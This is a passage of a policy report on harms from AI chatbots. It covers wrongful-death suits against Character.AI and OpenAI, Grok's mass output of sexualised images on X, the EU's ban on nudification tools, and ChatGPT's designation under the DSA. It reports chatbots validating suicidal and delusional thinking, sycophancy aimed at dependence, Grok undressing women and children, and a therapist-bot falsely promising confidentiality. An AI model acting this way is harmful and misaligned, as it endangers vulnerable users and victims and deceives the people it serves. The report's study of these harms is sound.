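Setzer's mother sued in October 2024, and her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit in the US against an AI company. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of it go ahead. The parties later settled, so no jury will decide whether Character.AI's design contributed to her son's death.

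Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Their lawyers' announcement, Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), alleges that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thinking. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), it also alleges that OpenAI has technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This allegation compares ChatGPT with a specific alternative design, much as Knox and colleagues recommend for deciding whether a companion does harm.

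OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer and argued that ChatGPT had urged the boy to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about what the boy's logs contain. In the 19 logs, too, chatbots sometimes discouraged self-harm and sometimes assisted it. The number of good replies does not show what effect a few bad ones had, or vice versa.

The other seven plaintiffs in the table sued together on 6 November 2025. Four suits concern deaths, including that of Lacey, who was 17, and three come from adults who survived. On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated these seven cases with the Raines' case and four others. Coordination puts cases with common questions before one judge to avoid duplicated work and conflicting rulings. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order made no finding about ChatGPT's safety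 or about what caused anyone's death.

In their petition, filed before the order, the plaintiffs say that the original eight cases all involve GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. These dates match those in Morrin and colleagues' reports. The plaintiffs also use identical words to allege "AI-related delusional disorder" in all eight cases. No such diagnosis exists, so the phrase is better read as part of the legal argument than as a medical finding.

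The number of suits has grown quickly. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen in July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The growth mostly reflects lawyers' work. Two firms brought the seven November cases and said at the time that they were investigating dozens of other potential claims. One tragedy can also lead to several suits. After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then died by suicide, a state case was filed over whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing and a federal case over whether it contributed to his death. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that a judge declined to halt the federal case in April 2026.

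Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The states also cite the products' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as signs that the company was trying to make users dependent. A claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove than a wrongful-death claim, because it depends more on what OpenAI knew and said than on what caused one person's illness.

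The documents disclosed in the lawsuits may be their most valuable result for researchers. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to question at least 20 company staff and obtain terabytes of records. If the courts make these records public, outsiders could learn what OpenAI measured before it released GPT-4o, and perhaps how accurately its systems detect suicidal intent.

Some people may also appear in more than one of these kinds of evidence, so adding up the logs, reports and lawsuits may count them two or three times. Brooks, one of the November plaintiffs, helped to connect the chat-log study's researchers with participants. The Human Line Project supplied logs to that study and all 185 reports to the other study.

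### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The filing is therefore not evidence that the allegations against its chatbots were true, or even that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy. It does make things harder for families with open claims, because a bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company and plaintiffs must compete with other creditors for the sale proceeds.

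Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.ai's app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million and the deal covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Both deals need court approval, and the hearing is on 7 and 8 December 2026. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the service running.

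Character.AI's proposed bankruptcy sale would transfer adults' chat histories to the new owner, but not the accounts or data of under-18s. But Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the company may have built its models from data it had no right to use, and that the court should find out before it allows a sale. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia have raised similar concerns. Their notice cites a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay between the two of them.

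The chats are also evidence for anyone studying harm. To compare teenagers' conversations before and after a product change, a researcher would need the histories that the buyer will not receive, so it matters a good deal whether someone preserves them securely or deletes them.

### How many cases would arise anyway

A chat log can prove that a chatbot endorsed a delusion, and a set of logs can show that this happens repeatedly and in recognisable stages. This already matters for a risk assessment under the DSA, because a provider can hardly call a documented harm unforeseeable. However, logs cannot show that chatbots increase psychosis overall because, as the sceptics argue, some users would fall ill anyway. The earlier illustration of this argument assumed a rate of two in 10,000 a year.

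Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019) estimated the actual rate in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, which pooled studies from before ChatGPT existed. They found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people per year, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7. Among 100 million chatbot users, the expected number is

100,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 = 26,600 new cases a year,

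or about 510 a week, even if chatbots have no effect at all. Suppose that only one in a hundred of these people discusses the new beliefs with the chatbot and gets an agreeable answer. That alone would produce 266 alarming chat logs a year, more than all the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed.

The calculation does not rule out harm from chatbots. If they raised the rate by 10%, there would be 2,660 extra cases a year among these users, which would be a serious public health problem. The total would be 29,260, still within the range of 22,000 to 31,700 expected if chatbots had no effect, based on the confidence interval. Chatbots would have caused only one in eleven cases, and the logs from those cases might look much like the rest.

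The background rate gives only a rough estimate of the expected number of cases. Psychosis most often begins in early adulthood and chatbot users are younger than average, so the expected number may be higher. However, the rate covers only people with a diagnosable disorder, and some of those who reported delusions to the Human Line Project might not have met the criteria.

Case reports could become much more useful if researchers also knew the total number of users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* recommends that companies give independent researchers and health authorities anonymised data on harmful episodes, including borderline ones. If a company also reported how many people used each version of its model, researchers could test the sceptics' objections by comparing the rate of harmful episodes before and after the April 2025 update. Denmark's health records would be a good place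 to start because they already cover a whole region's psychiatric patients and show when each one first sought help.

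## Sexualised images and other gender-based violence

In nearly all the cases discussed so far, the person harmed was using the chatbot, and it was hard to tell how they would have fared without it. Victims of sexualised images, by contrast, have often never used the tool, and there is little doubt about where the images came from. The number of people depicted and what happens to them afterwards are less clear.

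### Grok on X

The best-documented episode involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reports that xAI released a "spicy mode" for pornographic content in the summer of 2025 and in December began letting users edit existing photos. On X, people could ask Grok to alter a photo that somebody else had posted, without that person's consent and without notifying them.

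Use rose sharply on 29 December, shortly after Musk announced one-click editing, and grew further on 31 December, when he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's public account posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many. Many users asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses, and everyone on X could see the results. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a picture of herself on 5 January.

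Complaining publicly could lead to more abuse. When the influencer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, criticised Grok in public, users made more images of her, including some that showed her as a 14-year-old. She says X took twelve hours to remove a fake picture of her as a child.

At first, the only response was a Grok-generated post about weaknesses in its safeguards, rather than a statement from the company. X then warned that making illegal content with Grok would have the same consequences as uploading it. On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to create pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

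Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Fewer people see each of these images, which is an improvement for victims, but outsiders can no longer count them. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit AI-generated content on Grok.

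### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations in January. French prosecutors considered how to use the DSA. By March they suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde article cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

The European Commission also treated the images as a DSA matter from early January. Its investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, and it does not appear to have published preliminary findings, which would set out what it thinks X did wrong. Such cases are slow. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only this week, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At that pace,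 a case that began in January 2026 would reach the same stage in about September 2028. X could then reply, and the Commission could impose a fine only after a final decision, up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 for breaking transparency rules. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining Musk's attempt to overturn the fine. The case has no bearing on whether X properly assessed the risks of Grok.

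In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, now the parent company of X and xAI, on 23 November 2026. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first state lawsuits against the company over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. The states argue that Musk's businesses harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The states also allege that X falsely assured account holders that their data and images would be safe (Virginia Attorney General's Office, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*). False assurances are also the main charge in the eight states' case against OpenAI.

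A survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that Grok used photos of her to generate new illegal images. Musk denies having been aware of Grok producing any "naked underage images" (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*).

### Where the figure of 23,000 comes from

News reports often repeat that Grok made three million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. Both numbers come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), which used a random sample of 20,000 images from the about 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January.

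An AI tool then picked out photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. It flagged 12,995 images, or 65%. To find children, the researchers used an AI-assisted search and then looked at the images themselves to confirm that the person was clearly under 18. They found 101. Scaling up gives

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 images,

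or roughly one every 41 seconds for eleven days.

The estimate is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000. This range does not include other errors. The manual check removes adults whom the software mistook for children, but it cannot recover children whom the software missed, and it leaves out teenagers who could pass for 18. The researchers also took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, so the sample may be missing some of the worst images. These omissions suggest that the true number could be higher.

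Classification errors matter more than sampling error for the estimate of three million sexualised images. The tool had an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool flagged. The score would still be about 95% if one share was 100% and the other about 90%. The true total could then be as low as 2.7 million, if a tenth of the flagged images were not sexualised, or as high as 3.3 million, if the tool missed a tenth of the sexualised images.

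The journalists' estimate provides an independent check.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| All images by Grok | About 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million |
| Images classified | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women |
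| Share | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million |

Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted, and the journalists chose a cautious figure. The check is useful because the campaign group is not neutral. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

Neither total measures how many images were non-consensual, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the prompts or the original photos. Its three million includes any pictures that women requested of themselves and any of people who do not exist. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but that number is a central estimate, not a minimum. It may also include legal images, because a picture of a child in swimwear counts towards it whether or not it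 meets the legal definition. Such a picture can still be a serious wrong to the child. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images were still public on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*.

### From images to people

These totals are hard to convert into a number of victims. At its peak in 2023, the forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 per person. At the same ratio, 1.8 million images would depict about 160,000 women. This estimate could be far too low, because users on X also targeted ordinary women, who may have appeared only once or twice each. It could also be too high, because some of the women pictured may not be real people.

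A survey can count victims directly, but it misses those who never found out about the images. Its result also depends on whether the question covers only nudity or includes swimwear, and the Grok figures depend just as much on that choice.

Hotlines use a stricter standard. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove online child sexual abuse imagery, checks every item against the threshold for a criminal offence, according to its *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that in 2025 the charity assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. That is about a third of the campaign group's estimate for Grok's images of children over eleven days. This does not mean that most of Grok's images of children were legal, because the IWF can count only what its analysts see.

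Videos account for 3,443 of the IWF's items, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF (2026) reports this as a 26,385% increase, a figure that is so high mainly because the starting number was so small. More people reporting or looking for such videos may explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it, given its size. The IWF now calls realistic AI video of this kind commonplace. It placed 65% of the AI videos in its most severe category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images it assessed, which is why this material counts as gender-based violence as well as harm to minors.

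A fake sexual image can harm its victim even when everyone knows it is fake. A girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude of her still has to sit in class with them. The IWF warns that survivors of abuse can be harmed again, because people can train models on photos of the original crime. St. Clair's experience suggests that fear of more images may also keep victims quiet.

Individual accounts like these show which harms occur but not how common or lasting they are. Researchers could find out by following victims and similar people who were not targeted over time. They would have to account for any distress that began before the image, since bullies often pick someone they have already been tormenting.

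### Harm through words

Text alone can do similar damage. The IWF reports that child sexual abuse chatbots are accessible on the open web. These are a different problem from mainstream chatbots with weak limits, such as Meta AI, which Jaruszewski says allowed romantic conversations with minors. Meta can change its product, but someone who builds a chatbot for abuse will not add safeguards voluntarily.

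A chatbot could also help one adult to control another. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise cyber stalking and cyber harassment, and a system that writes fluent text can make a campaign of threatening messages easier to produce. The sycophancy described earlier may be a subtler danger. If a man asks whether his girlfriend's slow replies mean that she is seeing someone else, a chatbot that keeps agreeing could raise his confidence, as it did for the woman whose colleagues went to lunch without her. But the danger here would be to his girlfriend, who cannot see the conversation.

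The evidence described so far supports this only indirectly. The violent messages in the 19 chat logs were not necessarily about partners, and the victim in the Soelberg case was the man's mother.

Chatbots also give advice to victims. A woman who asks whether it is normal for her husband to check her phone may be in a dangerous relationship and, like the participant with the headache, may not know which details matter. A good reply would ask about threats, injuries and whether he can read the chat. None of the simulated-user tests discussed earlier was built around partner violence, so a good score on them does not show that a chatbot handles it well. Domestic violence counsellors could write the personas for a test that is, as psychiatrists did for SIM-VAIL, and should include the controlling partner as well as the victim.

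### The EU's ban on nudification tools

On 2 December 2026, the EU began to prohibit some of the tools themselves under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. Most of the regulation simplifies or delays other duties, and the Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, two months after the Grok scandal. Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

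Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* identifies three new provisions in Article 5 of the AI Act, which covers forbidden practices. Point (ba) covers AI systems that, without consent, generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful purposes such as criminal investigations and safety testing. The third is presumably the accompanying text limiting when these prohibitions apply.

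| Who | When the ban applies |
|---|---|
| Provider of a system intended to make such material | Always |
| Provider of any other system | If the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards |
| Deployer (an organisation or person using a system) | Only when using it to make such material |

Only the first row is an "outright ban", the term that Michael McNamara, one of the members of Parliament who led the negotiations, used for the rules as a whole. A general image generator stays legal if its safeguards are adequate. The preamble's examples include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also withstand foreseeable tricks that require no significant technical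 changes. If users get round them anyway, the provider must take reasonable steps to correct the problem. A single image that gets through therefore does not prove a breach, but a provider that ignored reports of the same trick for weeks would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps.

The ban also excludes ordinary bikini pictures, which were a large part of what women complained about in January. Point (ba) covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, but not partial nudity that leaves intimate parts covered and shows no explicit activity. Nobody has published the share of Grok's three million images that the ban would have covered.

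The AI Act may not cover private users, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. If a fifteen-year-old uses an AI tool to make a nude image from a classmate's photo, his conduct probably falls under criminal law, while the AI Act applies to the company that sold him the tool.

### New law or better enforcement

Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another law. X already had to assess and reduce systemic risks under the DSA, yet its three annual risk reports did not mention Grok. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. In Vergnolle's view, the safeguards were missing because the company chose not to build them, and another law will not help if nobody enforces the DSA.

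This argument is persuasive for X. The DSA even reaches further than the ban, because it also covers legal content such as the bikini pictures. The argument is much less persuasive for specialised nudification websites. The ten most visited had a combined 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). That is far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users for a single service, so these sites have no duty to assess systemic risks. The 2024 directive punishes people who share the images, but not companies that sell tools for making them. Without the ban, regulators could put pressure on these sites mainly through the larger services that lead users to them.

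The Commission is now using both laws. On the day the ban began, it used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading on their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Where an AI system is part of a very large platform, as Grok is on X, the Commission is responsible under both laws and is supposed to start from the platform's DSA risk assessment.

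On the first morning of enforcement, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. Their main safeguard seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up in which users confirm that they have consent. This is unlikely to be enough, because under the preamble, systems intended for such images should collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, and a user's confirmation does neither.

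Breaches of the ban are hard to prove. To avoid exploiting a real person, Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of someone who does not exist. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. But the ban protects only identifiable people, so a site could argue that it would have refused a real photo. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process uploads or test them with photos donated by real people. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

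## Which AI services must assess these risks

Only services that the Commission has designated as very large must assess systemic risks, whereas the ban on nudification tools applies to services of any size. There were 28 very large services after the August 2026 designations, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot among them.

### The designation of ChatGPT

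The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine rather than a very large online platform, the label that covers social networks and marketplaces. Search Engine Journal reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's search feature had about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026, three and a half times the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months to September, or roughly four in ten people in the EU. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI told Euractiv its published figures count only the use of ChatGPT for search, so the total number of users is presumably higher.

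The European Commission gives January 2027 as the date the new duties begin. Article 33(6) of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) allows four months from the day the Commission notifies the provider. OpenAI must have completed its first risk assessment by January, so it has to start the work earlier. Press reports disagree about the date, and *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November.

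### The case for calling it a search engine

The legal argument for the designation has four premises:

1. The DSA applies only to "intermediary services", which transmit, temporarily copy or store information that users provide.
2. Under Article 3(j), an online search engine is an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and "returns results in any format".
3. ChatGPT does this when it searches the web.
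4. At least 45 million people in the EU use it this way each month.

The definition of a search engine covers results "in any format", so a service need not produce a list of links to qualify. This makes it much easier for regulators to classify ChatGPT as a search engine. The definition also requires only that a service search all websites "in principle", so ChatGPT need not be excluded because website owners can keep their pages out of its results. They can do the same with Google, and Lorente and Gardhouse note that even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

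The AI Act's *Recital 119* supports this reading. It gives the example of a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results with its existing knowledge in a single answer, which describes ChatGPT's search feature well. However, recitals only guide interpretation, and this one belongs to a different law, which the EU passed two years after the DSA. No court had applied Article 3(j) to generative AI when Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* appeared in February 2026.

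There is also some doubt about which users to count. Article 3(q) counts people who have submitted a query and seen information "indexed and presented" by the search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, because ChatGPT determines automatically when to search and, in research they cite, did so for 46% of prompts. At one point they quote the definition as "indexed or presented", which would be easier to satisfy than the adopted wording. ChatGPT is over the threshold on either count, but a smaller rival might be over it on only one. For example, a chatbot with 60 million monthly users in the EU, 40 million of whom triggered a search, would qualify on Lorente and Gardhouse's count but not on OpenAI's, which includes only the users who triggered a search.

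### Who wrote the reply

The hardest premise to defend is that ChatGPT is an intermediary service, because an intermediary handles other people's information and ChatGPT writes its own replies. Lorente and Gardhouse trace this objection to a 2023 paper by Hacker and colleagues, who argued that users request the text but the model produces it. Hacker and colleagues also relied on a 2011 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Under that ruling, a company can lose its status as a host if it gives up its neutral position, for example by promoting what users have posted, and writing the content is a much bigger departure from neutrality than promoting it.

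Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT hosts users' prompts, even if it does not host its outputs. It stores prompts so that people can return to old conversations, and Lorente and Gardhouse treat typing a prompt as an implicit request for that storage. Custom GPTs fit the definition better. Their makers upload instructions and files for ChatGPT to store, and can then publish the GPT for any registered user to find. Because this makes users' content available to the public, Lorente and Gardhouse consider this part of ChatGPT an online platform. They do not say the same of private prompts, or of conversations shared by link, since ChatGPT has no public directory of those. They conclude that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform, and that OpenAI should assess the risks of both.

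This answers the objection for custom GPTs, but only partly for ordinary chats. If a man tells ChatGPT that his neighbours are spying on him, storing his message counts as hosting, but generating a reply that agrees with him doesn't. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, sees a third function in ChatGPT, closer to publishing its own content. The DSA has no category for this third function.

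One weakness of the objection is that it could also exclude ordinary search engines. Scholars have never agreed on which type of intermediary Google Search is, and the Commission designated it anyway. Lorente and Gardhouse would class it as a host because it stores queries. Whichever type Google Search is, there is a good case for classifying a chatbot that searches the web the same way. The 2011 ruling may also matter less than it seems, because Recital 18 of the DSA treats an active role as a reason to deny a provider protection from liability, not as a reason to release it from its other duties.

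The Commission adopted the word "hybrid" but not the double label, calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Next Web argues that the platform label would have protected OpenAI from liability by implying that ChatGPT's replies are other people's content. This probably overstates the danger, because under recital 18 the protection does not cover information that the provider itself supplies.

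### Conversations without a search

If the designation covers only ChatGPT's search feature, OpenAI may not have to assess the risk of emotional dependence, or much of the other psychological harm that the logs and lawsuits describe. For example, a woman might tell ChatGPT every night that nobody else understands her, and after a month stop answering her friends' calls. ChatGPT would have had no reason to search the web in those conversations.

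The Next Web, relaying a report by Politico, takes this narrower view of the designation. Asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but discussing whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, said that risks connected to the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency, fall outside the law's strongest obligations. Parts of the DSA support this view. Article 2(2) excludes any service that is not an intermediary service, and under recital 15, if only some of a company's services fall under the DSA, the rules apply only to those. Even recital 119 of the AI Act treats a chatbot as a search engine only "to the extent that" it searches.

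Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) set out a broader reading in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Article 34(1) extends the assessment to a service's "related systems", and they think there is a case that ChatGPT's chat function is one. Recital 84 supports this reading because it refers to all the algorithmic systems that may be relevant. They also mention Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, not its messaging service. That comparison seems to support the narrower reading more.

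The disagreement is about whether conversation is a separate service, which Article 2(2) would exclude, or part of the system that produces ChatGPT's search answers, which Article 34(1) would include as a related system. The way ChatGPT works favours the broader reading, in which conversation is included. A Snapchat user chooses between posting publicly and messaging a friend, who writes the reply. A ChatGPT user types into the same box whether or not ChatGPT searches, and often does not choose whether it does. If OpenAI trains a model to be agreeable, it is likely to be agreeable with or without search results.

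It would also be hard to draw a line within a conversation. Suppose that ChatGPT searches for only 5% of messages in emotional conversations, and that each message has the same independent chance. The probability that a conversation of 100 messages includes no search is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

Almost every long conversation would then include a search, and on the narrower reading OpenAI would have to assess a reply that used search but could ignore the next one if it didn't.

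The broader reading needs a limit, however, or a company's email service could become a "related system" of its search engine just because people use the same account for both. A sensible test would be whether the system helps to produce what the designated service shows its users. ChatGPT's language model clearly meets this test, and so does its memory if it shapes search answers. OpenAI would therefore have to assess sycophancy and relationship-seeking behaviour at least as features of the model behind its search answers. It is less certain that OpenAI must also assess harm from conversations that don't involve search. The wording of Article 34(1) favours including such harm, because it covers risks that stem from related systems and doesn't require the harm to reach the user through the main service.

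The Commission has given few clues. It designated simply "ChatGPT", as Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* points out, which leaves open whether it meant the whole product. Its announcement includes minors and mental well-being among the risks to assess, but the same list applies to Reddit and Roblox, which it designated on the same day. It had still not published the full decision in early September. Its first formal request for information from OpenAI may reveal more, especially if the request covers emotional dependence. OpenAI could settle the matter in practice by assessing these conversations anyway, and it already estimates how many users show signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

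### Four services compared

The table applies the DSA to four kinds of service, alongside the AI Act's separate duties for powerful models.

| Service | Systemic risk assessment under the DSA | Systemic risk duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes for search; disputed for conversations without a search | Yes, for OpenAI's most advanced models |
| Assistant built into a designated platform | Yes, as part of the platform's assessment | Depends on the model; the DSA assessment may be enough |
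| Companion app with fewer than 45 million EU users | No | Only for the model's maker, if the model is powerful enough |
| Model running on the user's own device | Normally no | Only for the model's maker, if the model is powerful enough |

The duty to assess these risks is clearest for assistants built into a designated service. *Recital 118* of the AI Act, as published on ai-act-law.eu, places AI models embedded in such services under the DSA's risk-management framework. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source says the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. X must therefore include Grok in its yearly assessment. It must also carry out an assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks, and one-click editing of other people's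 photos looks like such a feature. Grok's separate app and website are harder to classify. To be covered, they would need 45 million EU users of their own, or the Commission would have to treat them as related systems of X.

Most companion apps do not have to assess these risks. The proposed sale of Character.AI covers 21 million accounts, so the service would be below the threshold even if every account belonged to an active user in the EU. Ten companion apps with ten million EU users each could reach up to 100 million people without any of their providers having to assess these risks. The Commission can designate only platforms and search engines, and an app in which each user talks privately to one character, with no web search and no public sharing, is probably neither, so it could have 100 million users without being designated. Such an app still has to comply with EU consumer and data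 protection law. One that lets users publish their characters may count as an ordinary online platform, with lighter duties such as providing a way to report illegal content.

A model on the user's own device is even further from the DSA's scope. Recital 5 describes the services it covers as ones that providers normally supply "at a distance". Someone who downloads a small open model such as Qwen3.5-9B and runs it offline on a laptop is not using such a service, so nobody has to assess the risk, even though that model seldom discouraged self-harm in DelusionEval. A designated platform would probably have to assess the risk if it installed a small model on people's phones as part of its app, because Article 34(1) does not depend on where a related system runs.

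### Powerful models and popular services

The AI Act's duties depend on what a model can do, whereas the DSA's depend on how many people use a service. Hacker and colleagues point out that a systemic risk under the AI Act must be "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significant, and able to spread through the products that companies build on those models. They consider several meanings of "specific" and conclude, with some regret, that a risk qualifies only if it is markedly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

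Emotional dependence would struggle to meet that condition. Kirk and colleagues made people more attached to a chatbot using Llama-3.1-70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Its developer, Meta, trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

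This is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. A company can therefore use a model well short of the frontier to build a chatbot that people grow attached to. Conversely, a frontier model that only a few thousand engineers use could be subject to the AI Act's duties while its provider does not have to assess risks under the DSA.

The AI Act's code of practice, which model companies can sign to show that they comply, lists four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation might cover a chatbot that uses guilt to stop people from leaving. Under the code, companies should also consider risks to public health and fundamental rights, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will lead them to examine much beyond the four. The legal scholar Natali Helberger notes in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs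 Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* that an investigation under the DSA can extend from the model itself to how people might use it, which matters more for most of the harms considered here.

The two laws can also leave some risks unassessed. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a provider that manages an embedded model's risks under the DSA is presumed to have met the Act's corresponding duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This works only if the DSA assessment examines the model itself. As The Next Web observes, a teenager's dependence on a chatbot is not a systemic risk under the AI Act, and on the narrower reading of the designation it is not clearly a search risk either.

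### The UK and Australia

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires basic risk assessments from services of any size if they are search services or let users encounter each other's content. These services must assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, the risks to children. Ofcom, the regulator, told companies in November 2024 that they include apps on which people share chatbots they have made, and chatbots that search multiple websites. A companion app with 200,000 users could therefore have to assess its risks in the UK, even though the DSA's systemic risk rules don't require an assessment from one with 40 million users in the EU.

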